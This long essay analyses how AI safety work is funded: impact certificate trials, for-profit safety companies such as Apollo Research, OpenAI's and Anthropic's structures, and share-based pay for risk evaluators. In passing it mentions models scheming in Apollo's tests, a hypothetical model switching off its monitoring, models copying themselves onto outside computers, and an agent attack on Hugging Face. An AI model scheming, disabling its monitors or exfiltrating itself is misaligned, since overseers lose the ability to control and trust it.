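The second round was open to a much wider range of subjects. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander offered to turn rejected applications into certificates. He received 351 proposals and, by Manifund's count, gave $1.35 million directly to 33 of them. The market opened with 44 of the others listed. US securities law had limited the first trial to wealthy "accredited" investors. Anyone could invest in the second round, but they could only give their winnings to charity.

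Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, which they valued at about $200,000 in total. One donor supplied about $17,000 of the $50,000. When interest proved weak, he gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and one of them another $5,000. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments on the proposals, and most enjoyed the task. Some found the auctions and valuations baffling, and some strongly disliked the idea that they should seek a profit. Manifund concluded that it had still not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

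Five funders were possible buyers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Alexander's own next grant round, but many projects suited only one or two of them. Alexander warned investors that he might stop giving grants, and that he wouldn't buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. Good new applicants might also leave less money for old projects. His next round drew 654 applications, and he could fund only 42 (Alexander 2025, *ACX Grants Results 2025*). The buyers were due to pay in 2025. There appears to be no public account of what they paid, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors chose well.

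The results of Manifund's smaller experiments were not very encouraging. It paid $16,000 to 12 projects for Manifold's users, but the best of them had raised nothing from investors, so a plain prize would have worked as well. It made offers every month so that founders would get feedback sooner, but they declined all of them until the last round because the offers covered only the work done so far. Manifund also let entrants to the AI Worldviews Contest sell certificates for their entries, but few did, and none of those entrants won.

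### Why small trials may not settle the question

By 2026 enthusiasm had faded. Chen proposed a session on the future of certificates at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were speaking, and nobody signed up. He concluded that year that small trials hadn't been worth the complication. Few people can judge very young projects, and in the trials they had to learn unfamiliar rules for little money. If an investor's time is worth $100 an hour, spending 20 hours checking a project costs $2,000. That is half of a $4,000 investment, such as the one in Manifolio, but only 0.5 per cent of a $400,000 one.

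Chen now thinks that ordinary company shares and prizes can do much of what impact certificates do. Large funders could pay companies retroactively, as he proposed to Stewart, or buy shares from the early investors at a higher price. Founders and investors can use existing laws and customs to divide ownership, but shares don't solve the harm problem.

He still regards certificates as the best way known to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, because markets already direct trillions of dollars and no central planner could do the same. Many of the field's best organisations are nonprofits, which have no shares to sell but could sell certificates. With dozens of independent buyers, investors could back work they thought valuable without betting on one judge's taste. AI safety doesn't yet have those buyers. Coefficient Giving provides most of the philanthropic money, so an investor would mostly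 be guessing what one foundation would like.

A reader of Chen's account doubted that certificates would pay for much work that wouldn't have happened anyway, or that people would respond to a payment they couldn't count on. He suggested limiting a market to the graduates of one training programme. Chen thought this reasonable, but noted that a narrow enough market becomes a prize.

Manifund next plans to value finished work in imaginary dollars and publish the calculations, so donors can decide whether to trust its judgement. It may begin with funds that pass money on to others, because it knows more about them than about individual research groups. The exercise could show whether people can agree on what past work was worth, but not whether investors would find good projects, because nobody will have money at stake.

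### Payment from the far future

Chen has suggested, only partly as a joke, that the last buyer of certificates will be God or a superintelligent AI that shares human aims. The serious hope behind this is that if AI development goes well, people may become vastly richer and want to reward those who made it possible. Investors could act on that hope today. One might buy a certificate to sell in ten years to another investor, who would also plan to resell it, as long as they all believed that someone would eventually pay.

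A reward paid after the fact would have an advantage over a salary, because the researcher would receive it only if disaster had been avoided. But it could also reward someone who took a terrible risk and got lucky, and if the risk had ended in catastrophe, there might be nobody left to punish him.

For most researchers the money would come too late and be too uncertain. One who takes a $90,000 safety grant instead of a $250,000 job for five years gives up $800,000. She might see a 50 per cent chance of a safe and rich future, a 10 per cent chance that people in it would pay for old safety work, and a 20 per cent chance that they could trace her part in it. Together these give her a 1 per cent chance of being paid, so the reward would have to be $80 million to make up for her lost pay on average. People a thousand times richer than today's might easily afford that. But the reward can't cover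 her rent now, and if she were also rich by then, it would add little to her life.

Nobody can sign a contract on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Once the danger has passed, they will enjoy the benefit whether or not they pay, so they would pay only out of gratitude or fairness, or to encourage people who face some later danger. An unenforceable promise can still influence people if its maker has kept similar promises before. Investors who saw Alexander pay more than his judges recommended in 2023 had some reason to trust him in 2024, but they have no such evidence about people in the far future.

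Investors have risked little even when the possible buyers already existed. In 2024, the five possible buyers were organisations that together gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, and they planned to judge the projects within about a year, but investors risked only about $50,000. A rich backer can also disappear within months, as the FTX Future Fund did. The prospect of a later reward may reassure people who already want to do safety work, but it probably won't persuade many others to leave a well-paid job.

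An unexpected payment for old work can't have motivated that work, though it may help the recipient to continue and lead others to hope for the same. A donor who wants to change what people do now has to convince them in advance that the payment will come. She could put $10 million into a legally binding trust, name the judges, and set a date by which they must spend it. A researcher could then show the terms to an investor and ask for money to live on in the meantime.

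## Companies that sell safety products

Investors can also pay a researcher's living costs in the hope that customers, rather than a future donor, will repay them. To attract investors, the researcher needs a safety product, which is something people will buy that also makes AI systems less dangerous. It might be software that monitors an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and warns the owner when the agent disobeys instructions.

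Supporters of safety companies argue that customers will pay for safety, that sales show whether work is useful sooner than grants do, that investors can supply more money than donors, and that a company does more good as it grows. Their case depends largely on the last claim, because a company could attract customers and investors without making AI any safer.

### What customers will pay for

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets people trust online services. Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), so he stands to profit if AI safety companies do well. The fund has invested in Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where a model is running, and in the AI Underwriting Company, which writes insurance standards for AI agents.

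Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), he estimates that computer security makes up 5 to 10 per cent of the information technology market, and thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share of the AI market. If businesses spent $1 trillion a year on AI, that share would be $50 billion to $100 billion, at least 27 times the philanthropic funding that Manifund's directory projects for 2026. Hobbhahn accepts that the share could be much smaller, for example if AI systems turn out to be easy to align.

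Most of this money would buy protection for the customer. Suppose a company sells monitoring software to 50 banks and could add a detector for AI models that try to copy themselves onto outside computers. The detector would cost $1 million to build and prevent $50 million of harm, nearly all of it to third parties. If each bank would pay $10,000 for its own small share of the protection, the company would take in $500,000 and lose $500,000 on the detector.

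Laws can make customers care about harm to strangers by making them pay for it. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, added technical restrictions on sexualised images of real people after California's attorney general opened an investigation. But a fine or a lawsuit usually follows the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. Ralston himself doubts that purely profit-driven companies can deal with the most serious dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems, and wants public investment and international cooperation to address them.

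The best commercial opportunities are methods that protect both customers and the wider public. Hobbhahn gives the example of access controls, which stop a dishonest employee from reaching secret files and could also stop a misaligned model. A good interpretability tool might show why a chatbot gives wrong refunds, and also whether a more powerful model is hiding its aims. His argument assumes that future systems will be similar enough to today's for the same tools to work. He says the argument should not persuade people who expect safety to depend on new theory.

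### What a company learns from sales

A nonprofit funded by donations may wait 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, as Carol N and Austin point out, and its grantmakers often must guess what other people will need. A company can find out within days that nobody wants its product. If a research group spends a year on a test that no developer will run, its grantmaker may still admire the paper, but a company selling the same test would have no sales.

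Customers can report only the problems they notice. A hospital that buys a monitor for its AI models will soon complain if the monitor raises too many false alarms, but the hospital can't tell whether the monitor would catch a model that behaved well for months before doing something dangerous. If the seller makes the monitor less sensitive to please the hospital, sales may rise while the chance of catching such a model falls.

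Nonprofits can also get faster feedback by charging for useful work, so the benefit of that feedback isn't necessarily a reason to have shareholders. Manifund, a nonprofit, charges a 5 per cent fee on donations made through its website, so it would earn $500,000 from $10 million of donations and nothing if donors stopped using the site. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin Chen also praises charging for tickets to Effective Altruism Global, a conference series, because the sales give some idea of what the event is worth to attendees.

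Revenue can also draw staff away from safety research. Hobbhahn calls this getting "pulled sideways", and gives the example of a company that sells safety evaluations to frontier companies. Its customers may also want capability tests and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training models to do more. If those are more profitable, the company has a reason to move its engineers to capabilities work. Another company might stop selling to frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, and build ordinary business software instead.

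A founder can easily defend each year of capabilities work by saying it will pay for more safety research later, and sometimes that will be true. Hobbhahn admits he worries about persuading himself with such arguments. The problem is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's, because the founder can measure sales every week but may never be able to measure how much catastrophic risk the company has removed.

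Nonprofits drift too, towards work that impresses grantmakers or academic journals. But a grantmaker at least wants to reduce the same risks as the nonprofit, even if she is wrong about how, while a customer may not care about those risks.

### Investors' money and investors' power

Companies can usually raise more money than charities. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* claims that running a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year, enough for about 150 people, is extremely difficult, while companies of that size are common. That was a reasonable description of AI safety a few years ago, but donors have since become more generous. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research nonprofit received commitments of that size in 2025. Resolution's grant was $160 million.

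Investors may still have an advantage when a project suddenly needs much more money. Hobbhahn expects an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that venture capitalists act faster than philanthropists on average, which would help a team that had shown its method worked at small scale and needed to test it at large scale.

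In return for their money, investors gain influence over the company. Suppose an evaluation company earns $4 million of its $10 million revenue from one developer, and finds that the developer's new model deceives its users. Publishing the result might reduce the risk to the public, but the company could lose that customer. Investors who wanted to sell their shares next year could press the chief executive to stay quiet, or replace her if they controlled the board.

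Directors of a public benefit corporation have some legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of the company's mission, but they aren't forced to do so. In Delaware, where many American companies register, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit and mission, but members of the public can't. Carol N and Austin think the legal form helps a little against pressure from investors but is "definitely not sufficient".

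### When growth is worth more than a tax deduction

Founders also have to weigh a charity's tax advantage, which brings it 59 per cent more money from a donor taxed at 37 per cent, against a company's greater chance of growing. Carol N and Austin argue that becoming a company is worth far more than the tax advantage if it adds a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold. If the organisation otherwise stays the same size, its expected size is:

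0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

That is an increase of 90 per cent. The company's 1.9 is only about a fifth more than the charity's 1.59. If the chance of growing tenfold were below 6.5 per cent, the tax deduction would be worth more.

The comparison also assumes that an organisation ten times as large does ten times as much good. It often does less, because organisations do the best projects first and the hundredth researcher may add less than the tenth. A simple model sets the benefit equal to size raised to a power *a*. The charity's benefit is then 1.59<sup>*a*</sup>, and the company's expected benefit is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10<sup>*a*</sup>.

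| Good done by an organisation ten times as large | Charity with 59% more money | Company with a 10% chance of growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| 4 times as much | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Twice as much | 1.15 | 1.10 |

The two are equal when an organisation ten times as large does about 4.6 times as much good. If the company abandons safety work to grow, its expected benefit falls to 0.9, less than if it had stayed small. If growth leads it to do five times as much harm as it originally did good, its expected benefit is 0.4.

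The tax advantage also matters less when the money comes from foundations. A foundation's donors have usually taken their deduction already, so no deduction is lost when the foundation pays a company for research. The 59 per cent is therefore almost irrelevant to an organisation that expects most of its money from foundations.

### Products that speed up AI development

Some safety products also help developers make AI more capable. A tool that shows developers why their model keeps failing at long tasks can help them make it more reliable and more powerful. Software that automates safety research might automate other AI research just as well.

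Defenders of such products argue that their effect on capabilities is tiny, because frontier companies already employ far more people and spend far more money. This argument is more convincing for a narrow product than for a general one. Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities work and 100 do safety work. A tool that saves each group the work of ten people adds 10 per cent to safety research and 0.1 per cent to capabilities research. But if everyone uses a general research assistant that makes them 10 per cent faster, capabilities work gains the equivalent of 1,000 people and safety work gains 10.

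In the comments on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one commenter claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then limited the claim to frontier companies that build general AI. Oliver Habryka thought nearly all start-ups were good for the world, and that the harmful ones were mostly those trying to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. But he also thought safety-conscious founders were unusually likely to start such companies, because they expect powerful AI before most investors do and can earn the most money from that knowledge there.

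Safety products can also do harm by making a company look safer than it is. Presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety is called safety-washing. Suppose a developer pays an outside firm to test a model against 20 known attacks, then advertises that independent experts have tested it. The claim is true, but it may reassure customers and officials about dangers that nobody tested for. The testing firm may not correct that impression, because it wants the developer's business next year.

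Buyers and regulators can look for evidence that a test is serious. The testing firm should be free to publish a bad result and shouldn't depend on one customer, and the developer should have agreed what it will do if the model fails. Carol N and Austin are stricter about watchdog organisations, which they think probably shouldn't take any money from the AI companies they watch.

### Apollo Research

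Apollo Research has changed from a nonprofit project to a company, and its founders wrote about the risks beforehand. In May 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research* introduced a team of eight researchers and engineers who planned to test AI models for deception. They were considering a public benefit corporation that might sell audits or interpretability tools, but were "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives". They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money.

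Apollo received donations, but more slowly than it wanted. Open Philanthropy first granted it $1,535,480, according to *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and later gave another $2,178,700. On a 2023 fundraising page, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo estimated that it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year. It already planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year, but one supporter wrote on the page that he would rather it became a nonprofit than a company selling audits.

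Apollo Research's change from a nonprofit to a company took until January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Investors led by the venture fund 50Y, including SAIF, bought shares in the new company. Apollo did not announce how much they paid. An outside firm hired by Apollo valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price, so the nonprofit did not give its work to private shareholders for free.

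Apollo also reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. A mission director can object and ask awkward questions, but would need other directors' support to win a vote.

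Customers can now buy Watcher, a monitoring system for AI agents that write code. According to *Introducing Watcher for AI Oversight*, it checks for more than 20 kinds of failure, including deception, dangerous code and disobeyed instructions. A software company would want to catch all of these today, and a monitor that recognises deception might also be useful for more powerful systems. The product fits Hobbhahn's argument well, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet verified in practice that lessons from such products will carry over to those systems.

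So far Apollo has continued its public research. Before the change, it had published tests in which leading models schemed, meaning they pursued hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes continuing work on whether future models will scheme and whether training can prevent it, a published research agenda on monitoring, and policy work on AI systems that improve themselves. Philanthropists still pay for some of this. Apollo has been recruiting engineers for Watcher, but its recruitment notice also announces more research on control and monitoring.

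Apollo Research also argued in September 2026 that the common practice of testing only the finished version of a model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies with the same access as employees. The criticism keeps a promise Apollo made in 2023 to speak up if existing tests proved inadequate. Apollo might also earn money from the deeper evaluations it recommends.

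### Elicit, Goodfire and newer companies

Elicit sells software that helps people find and summarise academic papers. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to build AI systems whose reasoning people can check step by step. In 2023 it became a separate public benefit corporation and raised $9 million. Carol N and Austin report that Elicit's founders, like Apollo's, changed their organisation's legal form so it could grow.

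Ought had seen the tension between research and sales while it was still a nonprofit. In *AI safety needs great product builders*, a member of its team warned that too many crowd-pleasing features would slow its research on checkable reasoning, while too much research would produce interesting but useless ideas. A scientist who buys Elicit wants a quicker literature review. She may like seeing each step of the reasoning, but she has no particular reason to pay for a method that would help people supervise a much more powerful system. Habryka thought Elicit probably wasn't speeding up AI development much, but found it hard to say whether its overall effect was good.

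Goodfire sells interpretability tools to companies that want to understand and change what happens inside their models. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and it has published research on the inner workings of Evo 2, a biology model. Because Goodfire was never a nonprofit, its record can't show whether taking investors' money changed its research. One commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* counted it among the companies that clearly help. Another thought any real improvement in interpretability was good if someone could prove the improvement was real. A tool that only appears to reveal a model's reasoning could be worse than no tool, because a developer might trust it.

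White Circle's funding shows that investors will back a monitoring company that has no record of safety research. The company raised $11 million to control AI models in the workplace, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). RegTech Analyst's *White Circle raises $11m to hold AI accountable* lists staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the investors. These investors know where models fail, but some of them work for companies whose models White Circle might have to criticise.

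Luthien, a much smaller company, changed from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation in early 2026. It wanted to sell products while businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents, and found that grants arrived too slowly. The change was also partly due to one of its backers, the start-up programme Seldon Lab, which accepts only for-profit companies. The founders' shares carry seven votes each, so they can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but not from founders who change their minds. Luthien's charter also allows for an independent mission director, but the company has put off appointing one.

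Chen's organisation, Manifund, helps create such companies through Surplus, a three-month incubator in San Francisco that began in late July 2026. Surplus gives founders seed money, advice and introductions, and encourages them to make their organisations for-profit. Chen is most interested in public education, AI tools that help people reason and cooperate, and services for other organisations in the field. He expects nonprofits to receive a flood of donations and then need software and services that companies can sell them.

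A company that sells to AI safety charities would have customers but would still depend indirectly on donors. If a foundation gives a charity $1 million and the charity spends $50,000 of it on accounting software, the software company learns that the charity preferred its product to other uses of the money, but not whether the charity is making AI safer. If donations stop, the company loses these customers.

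A team could also test its idea before choosing a legal form. Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration. If the team finds a product that would improve safety, the money becomes an investment in a public benefit corporation. Otherwise, it becomes a donation to a nonprofit. The team would then have less reason to force its research into a product.

### OpenAI's change of structure

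OpenAI is the largest example of a nonprofit that took investors' money to pursue its mission. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 to build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work as well as people. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, which the nonprofit controlled, and limited how much investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and any returns above investors' limits would go to the nonprofit.

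In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would turn this company into a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's control. The plan removed the limit on profits. Altman told Fortune (2025) that a more familiar structure would help OpenAI raise money and buy other companies. Investors also pressed for the change. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, part of a $40 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on it, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded concessions before allowing it in October 2025.

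The nonprofit received shares in exchange. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, had promised that they would be worth more than $100 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) put their initial value at roughly $130 billion. Futurism reported that the nonprofit received 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent. If the nonprofit's stake was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

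Whether the nonprofit made a good bargain depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Assume, for simplicity, that the old limits would have let investors take the first $2 trillion. If OpenAI produces $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and gets $260 billion under the new ones. If it produces $20 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $18 trillion and gets $5.2 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit below about $2.7 trillion and worse above it. The nonprofit has therefore given up the most if AI transforms the economy, which is the case the old limits were meant for.

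The nonprofit's shares also give it a financial reason to avoid delays. If it postponed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by 10 per cent, its stake would lose $13 billion. It could still choose to postpone the model, since it controls the company and has a charitable purpose.

Defenders of the change can reply that no charity could have raised enough money to build frontier models, and that without it OpenAI would have had little influence. Critics, including former employees, say the company's safety project gave way to commercial pressure. By 2024 OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers reportedly left that year. Jan Leike's complaint that products had taken priority also fits the critics' view. But a company that sells monitoring software needs far less money than one that trains frontier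 models, so it may be able to refuse investors who would weaken its mission.

### Anthropic and the race

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation in 2021. They wanted to study the safety of advanced AI and believed they could do it best by building advanced models themselves. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but didn't release one publicly until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started a rush to commercialize AI. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading frontier AI companies.

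Anthropic's defenders argue that a company at the frontier can influence rivals and governments in ways that an outside institute can't. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the US defence department, with a $200 million contract at stake. A small company without a product the government wanted could have protested but would have had nothing to withhold.

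Critics reply that Anthropic sped up the race by adding another strong competitor. Each better Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their own sooner, and Anthropic's success makes investors more willing to pay for the next generation of models. Its safety research may help, but rivals could use safer training methods to make more attractive products and move faster. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or they might have made it more powerful while losing the arguments about caution.

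Anthropic's 2023 policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

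A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while equally capable rivals continued, less careful companies might release the same dangerous models, and Anthropic would lose the influence it was founded to gain. But the old pledge was valuable because it would apply when pausing was expensive. Competition led Anthropic to drop it, as critics of for-profit safety work had predicted. The new condition also gives a cautious company a reason to race, since it must get well ahead before it can pause. If several companies adopt the same rule and remain close in capability, none of them will pause.

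## Company shares and the people who judge risk

A frontier company can only pause for safety if someone tells it that a model is dangerous. That person is often an employee who tests the model before release and usually owns shares in the company. If she recommends a delay and her managers agree, customers may go to a rival and her shares may fall. The company needs her honest judgment, but she has a financial reason to say the model is safe.

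### What a delay costs the evaluator

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff receive an average of $1.5 million a year in shares. Suppose an evaluator has received that average for two years and holds $3 million of shares. If she recommended a six-month delay and it lowered the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $300,000, while a colleague paid entirely in cash would lose nothing.

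This can matter even if she doesn't lie. Suppose the new model tries to switch off its monitoring software in 3 of 200 test runs. She could treat the three runs as a warning, or blame a badly worded test and run it again. Both readings are reasonable, but she stands to lose $300,000 if she chooses the more cautious one.

An evaluator who is one of many has less at stake in each decision. If her opinion changes the outcome only one time in ten, a warning costs her $30,000 on average. The people who make the final decision have more at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, each held unvested share awards worth about $30.3 million at the end of 2025. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would have cost each of them about $3 million on those awards alone. The awards also depend on Anthropic's planned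 stock market listing, so a warning that stopped the listing could cost them far more.

### Why the fear of accidents is not enough

Shares also fall after a serious accident, which gives the evaluator a financial reason to be careful. If an accident would halve the share price, she would lose $1.5 million, compared with $300,000 from a delay. If the delay would prevent the accident, she is financially better off on average by delaying whenever the chance of an accident is above 20 per cent. This threshold is the fall in share price from a delay divided by the fall from an accident.

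| Fall in share price after an accident | Chance of an accident above which a delay protects her shares |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | none: even a certain accident costs her less than the delay |

A 20 per cent chance of a serious accident is already very high, and the threshold rises when the harm falls on outsiders. If criminals use a model to empty bank accounts in 30 countries, few victims will be able to prove which model the criminals used. The developer might pay no compensation, lose no customers and see little change in its share price.

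Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 2 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to other people, and delaying its release would cost shareholders $50 billion. Releasing the model would do $200 billion of harm on average, but shareholders would lose an average of only $10 billion, even if the courts took the whole company after a disaster. They would therefore lose less from a release than from a delay.

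A disaster that nobody survives has even less effect on a share price. In its prospectus, the document that describes the company to future shareholders, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That warning gives investors little reason to pay less for the shares because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's shares and bonds "perform identically" if Anthropic kills everyone. The evaluator would die too, which gives her a strong reason for caution, but a colleague without shares has the same reason. The only difference her shares make is that a delay would cost her money.

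### Paying evaluators in cash

In September 2024, Adam Scholl proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that companies give no shares to the staff who judge whether models are safe to build and release, and pay them in cash instead. Scholl thought that nearly everyone whose job was to sound the alarm stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. The argument assumes only that delays lower share prices and that money can influence judgement. OpenAI has since done the opposite, advertising for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post dealing with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit.

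The usual objection is cost. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash, and a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't offer an evaluator $850,000 a year. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* estimated that engineers at the largest AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand engineers would take roughly $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Replacing the shares of 50 evaluators, at OpenAI's average of $1.5 million each, would take $75 million a year. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, by the figures Mowshowitz quotes, so $75 million would be less than a thousandth of its reserves.

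Shares that evaluators already own are a harder problem. The best candidate for the job may have spent four years on another team and hold $5 million of the company's shares. Even if the company pays her only in cash from now on, the value of those shares will still depend on how well it does. The company could require her to sell, but staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. She may also expect the shares to triple and refuse the job rather than give up that gain, leaving the company with a less experienced evaluator. The company could instead buy her shares at the latest price and add a payment for the growth she gives up, though she and the company would have to agree on how much growth to expect. An employee who has promised her shares to charity may still want their price to stay high.

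Some people think holding shares makes an evaluator's warnings more convincing, because someone who gives up $300,000 to recommend a delay clearly believes what she is saying. Another reader of Scholl's proposal replied that a company should act on the evidence of danger, not on how much the warning cost the person who gave it. The person who had raised the argument agreed, but didn't expect companies to behave so well, and still favoured cash overall. Shares also give outsiders more reason to doubt an evaluator who owns $3 million of them and declares a model safe, and evaluators will probably approve models more often than they try to stop them.

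An evaluator with no shares may still be loyal to the company because she wants to please her manager, keep her salary and see her friends' project succeed. Colleagues may even trust her less if she seems to belong to a separate group with its own rules. Paying her in cash instead of shares would remove one pressure on her judgement, probably the largest financial one, but to be independent she would also need protection from dismissal and someone outside the product team to report to.

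An evaluator's independence doesn't help much either if her managers can ignore her. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. Paying evaluators in cash changes their advice, but executives with large shareholdings still have a conflict of interest if they make the final decision.

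Readers of the proposal suggested several alternatives, including paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then giving them a huge prize. Like other large prizes, this would shut out people without savings, and evaluators without an income would be easier to influence with other payments. It would also reward them for predicting disasters that the company then failed to prevent. Another reader suggested "windfall equity", shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly improves the world. This would discourage reckless releases, but someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met, and an evaluator with bills to pay might prefer $200,000 now to a share of a distant windfall.

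A third suggestion was to make the people who control or finance AI companies personally responsible for harm. Until the 1930s, American law similarly made shareholders in many failed banks pay an extra sum towards the bank's debts, often as much as the face value of their shares. In the example of the $500 billion company, a rule that let courts collect another $500 billion from shareholders would raise their average loss from $10 billion to $20 billion, which is still less than the $50 billion cost of a delay.

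### Tying pay to safety

By late 2026 no frontier company appears to have publicly adopted Scholl's rule for its evaluators or tied its executives' bonuses to reducing catastrophic risk. The closest parallel to the rule is in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses members of the company's board. Its trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic", according to Anthropic, and its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee.

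Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because its legal status as a public benefit corporation does not give directors a personal incentive to serve the public interest. The directors' pay may make this problem worse. From 2027, directors who are not employees will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, Financial Express reports, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will be in shares. Trustees without a financial stake will therefore choose directors who have one. Anthropic's founders also hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

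Executives elsewhere have even stronger reasons to care about the share price. Some Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if the company reaches a value of $9 trillion, Zillman (2026) reports in *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals*. Only a limited number of companies include AI in their bonus plans, according to *AI in Incentive Plans* by Haggerty, a pay consultant. Haggerty is writing about businesses in general, whose goals for AI may have nothing to do with safety.

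After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. This is a partial step towards paying for AI safety, because good security makes a powerful model harder to steal but doesn't stop it from deceiving its users.

A badly chosen safety target can reward executives even in a year with a disaster. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people and caused a vast spill. Transocean still gave its executives safety bonuses for that year, because its formula was based on the rate and potential severity of recorded incidents, and by that measure the company calculated that 2010 had been its best year. After public criticism, the executives donated the bonuses to the families of the dead. An AI company that counted blocked cyberattacks or harmful replies could make the same mistake,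 because one disaster would barely change an average taken over many harmless months.

A company could instead reward its leaders for keeping specific promises, such as completing every planned test before a release or giving outside evaluators access within a week. A board can check whether they kept these promises without having to predict a catastrophe, though executives may then promise easier tests. Delayed bonuses would help with problems that appear later. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for years and allowed banks to reclaim money already paid. If an AI company held back a $1 million bonus for five years, an executive who hid a failed test could lose all of it if the failure came to light in that time. But the company's directors would probably decide whether to take the money back, and they might not want to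 admit there had been a problem.

### Shares as a reason to stay quiet

Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused or broke the promise could lose vested shares, which are pay for work already done. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed.

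Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing staff, refused to sign, even though he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He also said he hadn't known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

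The episode shows that a company can use shares to discourage criticism, and that a threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Nobody knows how many people the threat silenced, because a former employee who said nothing may have had nothing to criticise. The danger came from the contract as well as the shares, since OpenAI could have attached the same condition to a cash bonus due after an employee left. Monthly cash pay is safer because the employee already has it.

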